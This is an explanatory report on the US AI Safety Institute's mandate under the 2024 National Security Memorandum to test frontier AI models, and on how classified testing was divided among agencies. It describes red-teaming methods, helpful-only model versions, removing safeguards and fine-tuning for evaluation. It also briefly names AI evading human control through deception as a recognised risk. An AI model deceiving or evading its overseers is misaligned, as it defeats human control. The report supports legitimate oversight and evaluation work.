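# The US AI Safety Institute's Mandate to Test Frontier AI Models under the 2024 National Security Memorandum

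## What was the AI Safety Institute, and how did it begin testing AI models?

The US AI Safety Institute was an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 to study the risks of the most advanced AI models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their new models before release. On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which made the institute the AI industry's primary contact in the US government for voluntary model testing and gave it tasks with deadlines. The memorandum assigned tests that require secret information to other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy. President Donald Trump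 rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, but the institute still exists under its third name.

Agencies did part of this work in secret and published only some of the rest, so for several of the memorandum's tasks there is no public evidence of whether anyone carried them out.

### Why a government would test a model before release

Companies test their own models before release, but their commercial interest in releasing them is one reason to want a second set of tests from someone else. The US institute's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains the reasons for outside testing. Outside testers can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest, and they may find weak points that the company missed and can still fix. The government learns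 what a new model can do and has some time to prepare. State testers can also use sensitive knowledge about who might misuse a model and how. The UK institute did not think such tests could certify a model as safe, because it considered the science too young.

The case for testing before release is strongest when a release is hard to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter later, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs) cannot recall the copies. Users can then remove the safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) lists the removal of safeguards as a security risk of models with public weights. Testing after release is also useful, because an update, a web search tool or further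 training can change what a model can do.

The tests vary in how much work they take. Automated question sets take the least, because a second AI model grades the answers using a rubric that experts wrote. Agent tests give the model software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model do harmful things. The UK institute has subject experts use the model, either to work through the steps of a particular crime or to pursue a broad goal and see how far they get with its help. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The UK institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

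The UK institute estimated that a light, automated screening takes one to two weeks, including the report, a standard round of testing takes another one to two weeks, and a full effort with expert red-teaming takes several weeks. It called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards. A company about to launch a model may not want to wait that long, so testers prepare and review their tests before the model arrives.

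Testers also need more access than an ordinary customer account provides. If a model refuses to answer a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, the tester learns that the safeguards held once, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer, which somebody more persistent may get. The UK institute therefore wants both the version of each model that the company plans to release and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse. It also wants to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to see how much more it can do. In addition, it wants regular talks with the company's engineers and the results of the company's own tests. Even with all this, the UK institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the limit of what a determined attacker might get out of a model.

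The testers also need to protect their questions. If a company records them, it could train later models on them and spoil the test, so the UK institute asks for guarantees against logging. It also uses code names for the companies and for each round of pre-release testing, because an unreleased model is a trade secret. These preferences come from British experience and don't show what American companies agreed to give the US institute, but they are a fair guide to the access that thorough testing would require.

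### From executive order to institute

NIST was in some ways an odd home for this. It has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years and is not a regulator. NIST describes its AI guidelines as voluntary, and the technical standards it supports are voluntary too, as is its best-known earlier work in the field, the AI Risk Management Framework. The House Science Committee (2026) traces that framework to a task Congress gave the agency by statute. An agency like this has experience in developing measurements and getting companies to cooperate, but it does not usually compel them.

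Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, including procedures that developers could use to red-team their own models. NIST was also to start work on benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores) for capabilities that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the main examples. That section did not mention an institute. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, including the results of their red-teaming. It did not require companies to let the government test the models itself, so that testing was voluntary.

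Two days after the order, on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in a speech during the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the new body would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The specific jobs it listed were mostly those of a standards agency: developing standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. It also said the institute would work with its British counterpart.

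Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision. NIST summarized the problems the institute meant to work on, including the lack of standard measures for advanced AI and the poor state of testing methods. The institute therefore had to develop its tests and find models to run them on at about the same time.

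By then the institute was putting testing first. Kelly described its work in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, which published it as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. She began with building sets of tests for new models before deployment, and added that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute. That general commitment did not settle which models the institute would see, or when.

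### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 NIST announced that the institute had signed separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the agreements the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each sets up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks.

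The companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, which 16 AI developers had joined by then, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop judged that the new agreements went deeper because they let the government review the models. They were still voluntary, and Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described memoranda of this type as not legally binding. The agreements also came at a convenient time for the industry, during what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) described as a growing push for regulation, including a contested measure in California.

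NIST's announcement did not define "major new models" or give a minimum number of days for testing. It did not mention helpful-only versions, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, or fine-tuning, all of which the UK institute regards as important for good tests. Nor did it mention any duty on a company to delay a release or fix a problem that the testers found. In return, the institute planned to offer feedback on possible safety improvements.

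It planned to give that feedback together with the UK institute, with which it already had a memorandum of understanding to work on a common approach to testing. The American institute was new and had few tests of its own, so it could learn a lot from the British one, which was further along. The UK AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reports evaluations of 16 models in that year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all let the institute test their most advanced systems.

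The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. In May 2026, a spokesperson said the partnerships with both companies were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The memorandum and its vocabulary

A national security memorandum is an instruction from the President to government agencies. It can direct NIST to seek models for testing but cannot require OpenAI to supply them. Section 8 of NSM-25 (White House, 2024) includes the usual limits that agencies must act within existing law and the funding Congress provides, and that nobody can enforce the memorandum in court. A later president can withdraw such a document without asking Congress, as Trump did.

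Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 required the President's national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff to oversee the drafting of a memorandum on AI and national security. The resulting memorandum runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and also has a classified annex. Much of it covers subjects other than model testing, such as visas for skilled workers, electricity for data centres and the military's own use of AI. The instructions on model testing are in section 3.3.

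When Biden signed the memorandum, the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were eight weeks old. It instructed the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, and FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* noted that this followed the deals already in place. A senior administration official told CSIS that the memorandum was "a formal charter" for an institute that had already secured voluntary testing agreements. The memorandum gave the existing practice official standing, deadlines, and a place among the other agencies. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as the institute is now called, still describes it as industry's primary point of contact within the government.

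Section 3.3 uses two terms for the models it covers. A *frontier AI model* is "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition has no fixed threshold, so older models drop out of the category as better ones appear. The instruction to test before release applies to frontier models.

The other term, *dual-use foundation model*, comes from Executive Order 14110 and depends on size and danger. It covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), are trained on broad data, and work across many contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological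 or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets this definition qualifies even if it has safeguards. The memorandum uses the term in its provisions on the institute's guidance to developers and on warnings about models that could do significant harm. The two categories overlap heavily, but a small model with excellent scores could qualify only as a frontier model, and a dangerous model from two years ago would qualify only as dual-use.

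Testing can also be unclassified or classified. *Unclassified testing* relies on information that is not secret, and the testers may be able to publish their findings. *Classified testing* uses secret information, staff with security clearances and secured computers, and the results may never be made public. It is needed for nuclear weapons, for example, because testers can't grade a model's answer about warhead design without knowing the right answer, which the government keeps secret by law. The memorandum put the institute in charge of unclassified testing before release for every risk except the nuclear one, which it assigned to the Department of Energy. Agencies with secret knowledge of their fields were to build up classified testing. Both kinds were voluntary for the companies.

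### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: Harris announces the AI Safety Institute (AISI).
- 29 August 2024: NIST announces the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
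- 5 June 2026: Trump signs a new memorandum, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump tells agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", an order covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

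## What did the memorandum order the institute to do, and by when?

The institute's orders are in three subsections of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Subsection 3.3(c) gave the institute two standing roles, 3.3(d) limited those roles, and 3.3(e) assigned tasks, most with deadlines. Biden addressed the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce and many other officials, but not to NIST or the institute. The orders therefore formally went to the Commerce Department, "acting through" the institute, and the department was responsible if the institute missed a deadline.

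### Contact for developers and leader of unclassified testing

Under 3.3(c), the institute's first role was to be the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing of frontier models, before and after their public release. The White House fact sheet released with the memorandum described the role more broadly, calling the institute US industry's "primary port of contact in the U.S. Government". A company with a question about export controls or visas would still have to go elsewhere. The word "primary" also allowed other agencies to deal with developers directly.

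The second role was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, on behalf of the whole government. For this, the Commerce Department had to "establish an enduring capability", which presumably meant a permanent staff with its own tests and computers. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, highlighted this phrase in the center's commentary on the memorandum, *Noteworthy* (2024). He contrasted it with the many one-time reports that the 2023 executive order had requested. The order to build the capability has no deadline, so compliance can only really be judged by whether the institute kept testing new models year after year.

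Subsection 3.3(c) lists four risks for these tests: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which broadly means what a model can do without a person directing each step. The institute could add other risks, except nuclear risk. That exception is in the sentence on unclassified testing, so it applied even to tests for nuclear risk that used no classified information.

The tests were also to cover risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, with examples including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. This part of the order is weaker because it applied only "as appropriate", and none of these risks appears in the list for the first two models the institute was to test. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS welcomed the attention to privacy but thought such testing would work better if the United States had a comprehensive federal privacy law to build on.

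### What the institute was not to judge

Under 3.3(d), every agency kept the right to test AI systems it was considering buying, including before their public release. The agency that wanted to use a model, not the institute, was also responsible for judging whether it was suitable for the government's own national security work, under a separate framework that the White House published the same day.

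A model could easily pass one kind of test and fail the other, because the two assess different things. If the Defense Department were considering a model for intelligence analysis, it would need to know whether the model was accurate enough for that job and whether using it would be lawful and secure. The institute would examine what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the model once it was on the market.

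This division limited the institute's leverage over developers. The government has leverage when it decides whether to buy a developer's product, and 3.3(d) kept the institute out of those decisions where national security was concerned. The division also meant that a company dealing with the institute might still face separate tests by each agency that wanted its model.

### The tasks and their dates

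The memorandum expressed its deadlines in days from 24 October 2024. Converted to calendar dates, the institute's own tasks were these:

| Due | Task | Clause | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before their release | 3.3(e)(i) | "shall pursue", "subject to private sector cooperation" |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models, on five topics | 3.3(e)(ii) | "shall issue" |
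| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Benchmarks or other methods for measuring general capabilities | 3.3(e)(iii) | "shall develop or recommend" |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days), then at least yearly | Report to the President on safety assessments of frontier models | 3.3(e)(v) | "shall submit" |
| No date | Passing on findings of significant danger to a model's developer | 3.3(e)(iv) | "shall serve as the primary point of contact" |
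| No date | A lasting capability for unclassified testing before release | 3.3(c) | "shall establish" |

Section 6 also required the Commerce Department as a whole to report to the President by 21 July 2025. The report had to cover everything the department had done under the memorandum and include a plan for further action. The department then had to report every year for at least five more years.

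### An effort or a result

Most of the verbs in the table require a finished product. To "issue" guidance, for example, the institute had to put out a document, which it could do without any company's consent. The order on model testing is weaker. The institute had to "pursue" the tests, which means trying to bring them about, and the order was explicitly conditional on private sector cooperation. A company could refuse to have its unreleased model tested, and the institute would still have complied if it had made a serious attempt.

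The drafters seem to have chosen these words with some care. In 3.3(f), which covers classified testing, the NSA "shall develop" a capability for cyber tests, while the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" one for nuclear tests. The soft wording makes sense for the institute because no company had to cooperate. If the institute had been ordered to complete two tests, it could have failed through no fault of its own.

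The testing order did place a real demand on the institute, which already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and so had good reason to expect some cooperation. If it had tested nothing by April 2025, it would have had to explain why. A serious attempt would at least have meant asking for access to models due for release in those months and having tests ready to run on them.

Once a company agrees to testing, the clause also returns to mandatory language, stating what the tests "shall assess" and with whom the institute "shall share feedback".

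### The test of two models

The two-model test had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into computer systems;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities;
- give rise to other risks that the institute identified.

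The fourth item covers the indirect danger that a model that couldn't do much harm itself might still do most of the work of building one that could. The clause joins the items with "and", so on a strict reading, testing cyber skills alone would not have been enough.

The other requirements were easy to meet. The testing only had to be "preliminary", and the clause doesn't specify a method, a level of access or a minimum number of days. A light automated screening, for which the UK institute allows a week or two, could probably have satisfied it. Both models could have come from the same company, but they had to be frontier models, not small or outdated ones, and the institute had to test them before release. The law firm Covington's client summary describes the two-model test as running both before and after release, but only the institute's general contact role extends to released models.

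The institute had to send its results to the national security adviser, the developer of each model and, "as appropriate", other agencies, and tell them what risks it had found and what might reduce those risks. The clause ends with "prior to deployment", which could refer either to sharing the feedback or to the mitigations. Covington takes it to mean the sharing. This makes little difference in practice, since a developer can't fix a problem before release without hearing about it by then. The developer had no duty to act on the advice or to delay its launch.

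Neither the public nor Congress was on the list of recipients. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, criticized the memorandum more broadly in the online journal Just Security for requiring several reports to the President or the national security adviser but none to Congress. The institute could therefore have done everything 3.3(e)(i) required without leaving a public record of it.

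### Guidance and benchmarks

The guidance was for developers of dual-use foundation models, the category defined by danger rather than performance. It had to explain how to measure capabilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks. It also had to address societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. The remaining three topics were how to develop measures against misuse, test whether those measures work, and manage risk from before development through release.

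Clause 3.3(e)(ii) told the institute to build on the guidelines that Executive Order 14110 had required. Covington connects this instruction to a draft on managing the misuse risks of dual-use models, which NIST published in July 2024. The trade news site MeriTalk judged on the day of the memorandum's release that the institute was already "ahead of the curve", because it had this draft and the two testing agreements. Relying on the executive order turned out to be a weakness, because Trump revoked it three months before the guidance was due.

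To comply fully, the institute would have had to publish guidance on all five topics by 22 April 2025. A draft for public comment might have been enough, since the clause requires the institute to "issue" guidance and doesn't mention a final version. One practical reason to read it as requiring a final version is that, under 3.3(g), agencies releasing their own models trained on biological or chemical data had to adopt the institute's guidance on those subjects once it was issued, and it is hard to adopt a text that may still change. The guidance would be voluntary for private developers in either case.

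The benchmark task was easier to satisfy. The institute had to "develop or recommend" benchmarks "or other methods" for assessing what AI systems can and can't do in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. It could add other categories that mattered for national security or public safety. The institute could have met the order by publishing a list of good existing tests in the four named fields.

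Dangerous work often depends on general skills of this kind, though the skills are not dangerous in themselves. In the CNAS commentary, Withers welcomed their inclusion in the institute's mandate. He wrote that the models of 2024 had trouble keeping to a goal over long periods, and that progress on this weakness alone could change what AI could do in autonomous hacking, weapons-related experiments and military research. The institute's benchmark recommendations could also have influenced which models counted as frontier models, since the memorandum's definition rests on benchmark scores.

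### Warnings to developers and reports to the President

If the institute or any other agency determined that a dual-use foundation model "could be used to harm public safety significantly", clause 3.3(e)(iv) required the institute to serve as the government's main channel for telling the developer and passing on any recommendations for reducing the risk. For example, if the NSA found in its own tests that a model was unusually good at attacking power grids, the developer would normally hear about it from the institute.

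This clause applies to models already on the market as well as unreleased ones. It has no deadline, and it doesn't define "significantly" or set a procedure for making the determination. It also doesn't address how to share findings from classified tests, which may contain details that the developer's staff aren't cleared to see. The developer remained free to ignore the recommendations.

The institute had to notify a company only once an agency had determined that the company's model was dangerous. An outsider can't infer much from the absence of public warnings, because agencies may have found no dangerous models, or the institute may have warned a company privately.

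The yearly report to the President, through the national security adviser, had to summarise the findings of safety assessments of frontier models, including those that other agencies or companies had shared with the institute. It also had to state whether the institute had thought any risk needed mitigation, how well the mitigations had worked, and whether the scientific tools behind the assessments were adequate. Testing bodies are not usually required to report on the weaknesses of their own tests, but the requirement made sense because the field's methods were so immature.

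The institute would have fully complied for the first year by delivering a report containing all this by 21 July 2025. The memorandum did not require it to publish the report. If the institute had delivered the first report on the deadline, the second would have been due by 21 July 2026, about six weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum.

### How analysts read the designation in late 2024

The administration presented the institute's role as part of a plan to move faster. In his speech launching the memorandum, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that uncertainty about safety makes agencies slow to adopt new systems (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). He compared AI with the early railroads, where safety standards had allowed trains to run faster. He listed testing the most advanced systems before release among the steps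 needed for people to trust American AI, and he asked Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements.

The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, praised the memorandum and pointed to the institute's role in it, FedScoop reported. The council also urged the government to draw on the industry's expertise. *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the law firm Fenwick, calls the institute's designation a "coronation". CSIS considered the sections on the institute the clearest account so far of how AI safety relates to American national security.

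In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the AI Safety Institute's stronger role but called on the government to move from voluntary testing towards compulsory requirements. Before the memorandum's release, a reporter on the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) asked whether the administration would make the companies' commitments less dependent on "the whims of these CEOs". An official replied that work with Congress on proposals for regulation was continuing, and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

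Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raised the most detailed doubts about the designation in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. He counted eight deliverables due within a year for which the institute was fully or partly responsible. He didn't list them, but section 3.3(e) accounts for four, and the rest are probably tasks that the institute shared with other agencies, such as a roadmap for classified chemical and biological testing. He thought the institute lacked the money and staff for all this, and that it would need technical talent to do the testing and people with bureaucratic skill to deal with other agencies.

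He also thought the role of central contact lacked detail. He warned that companies might complain to the institute when another agency stopped using their products, although the institute would have had no part in the decision. Subsection 3.3(d) addresses this by leaving such decisions to the agencies that buy the products, but the institute would still have had to explain that to the companies. His other criticism, that the division of work between the institute and the expert agencies was unclear, is harder to dismiss. The memorandum separates unclassified from classified testing, but both the institute and the NSA were to test for cyber risks, so a company might reasonably be unsure which to approach first.

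Several commentators doubted that the orders would survive the presidential election of 5 November 2024. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, writing about another of the memorandum's tasks, noted that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. Every dated task in 3.3(e) had such a deadline, the earliest three months after the inauguration. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, wrote in Just Security that it was not certain the memorandum would remain in force under a new administration. After Trump's victory, the law firm Covington told its clients that he might rescind, replace or keep it. Trump had promised to revoke the 2023 executive order, but the firm thought the AI policies of his first term gave some reason to expect continuity. Those policies included a 2019 order calling for a plan to protect American AI technology from foreign competitors.

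## How was classified testing divided among the agencies?

NSM-25 gave classified testing to agencies that already worked with the relevant secrets. Subsection 3.3(f) deals with cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, and 3.3(g) with chemical and biological ones. Nuclear risk here means nuclear explosive weapons, while radiological risk means the spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as with a "dirty bomb". Under 3.3(c), the classified tests were to be "complementary" to the institute's unclassified ones.

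The table lists the testing tasks, with the day counts in the White House text converted to dates.

| Risk | Lead agency | Classified? | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Yes | Develop a capability for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Both kinds | Seek to develop a capability for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
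| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | At "an appropriate classification level" | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Not stated | Send the President an assessment of the year's findings | 21 July 2025 (270 days), then at least yearly |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute, jointly | Plan for classified tests | Write a roadmap | 22 May 2025 (210 days) |
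| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Yes | Set up a pilot project with staff and facilities for tests | 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
| Chemical and biological | Homeland Security, in support | Yes | Advise on proposed tests, their results and ways to reduce risk | No date |
| All | Every agency that runs or funds safety tests | Both kinds | Share results with the institute | 30 days after each test |

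The table omits system autonomy, one of the four risks on the institute's list, because the memorandum did not ask any agency to test it with classified information. All the fixed dates fell after Biden left office, as did those for the institute's own tasks.

### Cyber tests at the NSA

The NSA collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its AI Security Center, which became the Super Intelligence Security Center in autumn 2026, had 120 days to develop tests of a model's capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests had to assess how much misuse of a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The ability to detect threats can help attackers as well as defenders, because a model that finds a flaw in software can help someone either repair it or break in.

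The order required the NSA only to develop a testing capability, so the agency could have complied in full by 21 February 2025 without testing any commercial models. It didn't set a number of models to test or a time limit for each test, and it didn't require a separate report on the findings. The NSA had to report every year on all its work under the memorandum, but that report went to the President only as an appendix to those of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Department.

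The memorandum gave the NSA the job of building the classified tests and required it to coordinate with the institute. CSIS instead describes this clause as telling the institute to begin working closely with the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA's role later grew, and by August 2026 it had a key part in a new voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

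### Nuclear and radiological tests at the Energy Department

The Energy Department's orders were far more detailed. It was to work mainly through the NNSA, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security, and in close coordination with both the institute and the NSA. The testing capability had to include:

- computers and facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data (the legal category for protected information on nuclear weapons and nuclear material) and secret information about threats;
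- automated tests, which the department would update regularly;
- an interface through which people could red-team a model;
- "technical and legal tooling" for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely.

The last item applied to the government's own models, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and companies' proprietary models. The Energy Department could test an open-weight model without asking the developer. It needed a company's consent only for a proprietary model, which it would have to copy onto a secured computer under an agreement protecting the company's trade secrets. Such transfers are possible. The department's Los Alamos National Laboratory has described plans to let researchers use OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer once the machine is on a classified network. That arrangement was for research, not for testing whether the models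 were dangerous.

The first evaluations had to cover a frontier model's "radiological and nuclear knowledge, capabilities, and implications". The department was to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might make it more capable. It had 30 days to finish once the NNSA had the model at the right classification level. The time needed to negotiate an agreement and install the model on a secured computer didn't count toward the 30 days.

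The first order only required the department to "seek to" develop the capability, but the second required it to use that capability ("shall use") to complete the first evaluations two months later. If the department had tried to build the tests and failed, it would have complied with the first order but been unable to comply with the second.

The yearly assessment resembled the institute's own report to the President. It had to summarise each evaluation, comment on whether the scientific methods were adequate, and recommend whether to take corrective action, which could include steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. The drafters presumably had in mind a model that revealed protected design information after being trained on it or piecing it together from public sources.

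### Chemical and biological tests, mostly still to plan

The memorandum was much less ambitious about chemical and biological weapons. It said "the United States Government" shall advance classified evaluations but didn't put one agency in charge of them. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute were to write a roadmap together, in consultation with the Defense Department and others, and share it with the national security adviser.

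The roadmap had to consider the scope, scale and priority of future tests, the protection of secret information, how to sustain the methods over time, and safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for weapons development. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) is slightly stronger, listing these as subjects the roadmap "will include". The memorandum itself uses "consider", so a roadmap that discussed the safeguards and left the details for later would have met the requirement.

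Sixty days after the roadmap, the Energy Department had to establish a pilot project with the expertise and facilities for classified tests. The clause did not require the pilot to test a model by any date. The institute was supposed to pursue unclassified tests for the same two risks, biological and chemical, by 22 April 2025. If the agencies had kept to the schedule, the government's first findings on these risks would probably have come from the institute, well before any classified testing began.

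Homeland Security had a supporting role with no end date. It was to supply threat information, help judge whether a proposed classified test was feasible, interpret the results, and advise other agencies on how to reduce the risks. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, water systems and similar services, also had to keep applying the institute's guidance. The memorandum did not assign CISA any model tests of its own.

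The rest of 3.3(g) covered other ways to make biology and chemistry safer. The National Science Foundation had until 22 April 2025 to try to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary rules for publishing biological and chemical models and data that people could misuse. By 21 June 2025, several agencies had to support the use of powerful computers and AI for biosecurity, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. White House offices had until 17 April 2026 to write guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer.

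### Why the work was split

Nuclear testing is the clearest case. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published six weeks after the memorandum, shows how far a developer can get without secret information. Nine outside experts tried to get help with nuclear or radiological weapons in 42 conversations with a version of o1 that was not trained to refuse dangerous requests. After further review, 32 conversations counted as low risk and ten as medium risk. OpenAI also gave the model 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones that required specialist knowledge.

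OpenAI concluded that the version with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone make such a weapon. But it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not assess some steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's collaboration. A NIST tester without access to classified information would have had the same problem. This may be why the memorandum gave the Energy Department the lead on all nuclear testing, including the unclassified part, so that one set of experts could decide which questions were safe to ask in unclassified tests.

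Biology is different because much of the dangerous knowledge is in scientific journals and university laboratories. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the same model's answers on biological threats with answers written by other experts. The reviewers judged the version without safeguards more accurate in 75% of comparisons. A contractor's specialists also tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological threats and found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources. A civilian institute could do this kind of work, which is consistent with the memorandum giving it the lead on unclassified biological tests and making only plans for the classified ones.

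Testing was also split because some of the best information on foreign hackers or weapons programmes is secret. Testers need to know what attackers can do without a model to judge whether it makes an attack easier. The NSA and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories also already had cleared staff and secured computers, which a new office in a standards agency would have needed time to acquire.

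The fear of misunderstanding is specific to chemical and biological weapons. The United States has joined treaties that ban both. A secret government project to test how well a model can help produce a pathogen could easily look like a weapons programme to another country, especially if the testers tried the model's instructions in a laboratory. The memorandum required the roadmap to take this problem into account but did not require this for tests of nuclear risks, probably because the United States openly has nuclear weapons.

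Giving the tests to security agencies also had a disadvantage, since these agencies are potential customers for the models. The NSA might see a model's ability to break into computers as both a danger and a useful tool. Subsection 3.3(f) has no rule on whether an agency could use what it learned in a safety test for its own operations, or keep using a model that a company had supplied only for testing. Officials didn't always separate safety testing from the agencies' own use of models either. On the White House press call before the release, when a reporter asked about unreliable commercial products in national security work, an official pointed to the classified testing by the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department.

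### How the parts were to connect

The main link between the agencies was section 3.3(f)(i), which required every agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems to give the institute the results within 30 days of completing them. The rule also applied to agencies without tasks of their own. If the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid a university to test a model for biological risk, the NIH would have had to share the results.

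Agencies had to protect classified and controlled information when sharing results, which limited the rule's value. The most serious findings would often be the most secret, so the institute might receive only a summary, or nothing it could pass on. The rule also applied only to the other agencies, while the institute had to share its own results with them "as appropriate".

The second link was a group that the memorandum didn't mention by name. On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

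- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the NIH, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out the memorandum's "whole-of-government approach". Members were to contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The planned subjects included all the risks in 3.3(f) and 3.3(g), plus critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Specialists from other agencies could therefore take part in the institute's work as well as exchange results afterwards.

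One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its work on generative AI. PNNL (2024) reported that Baweja expected the taskforce to let safety experts evaluate models before their release.

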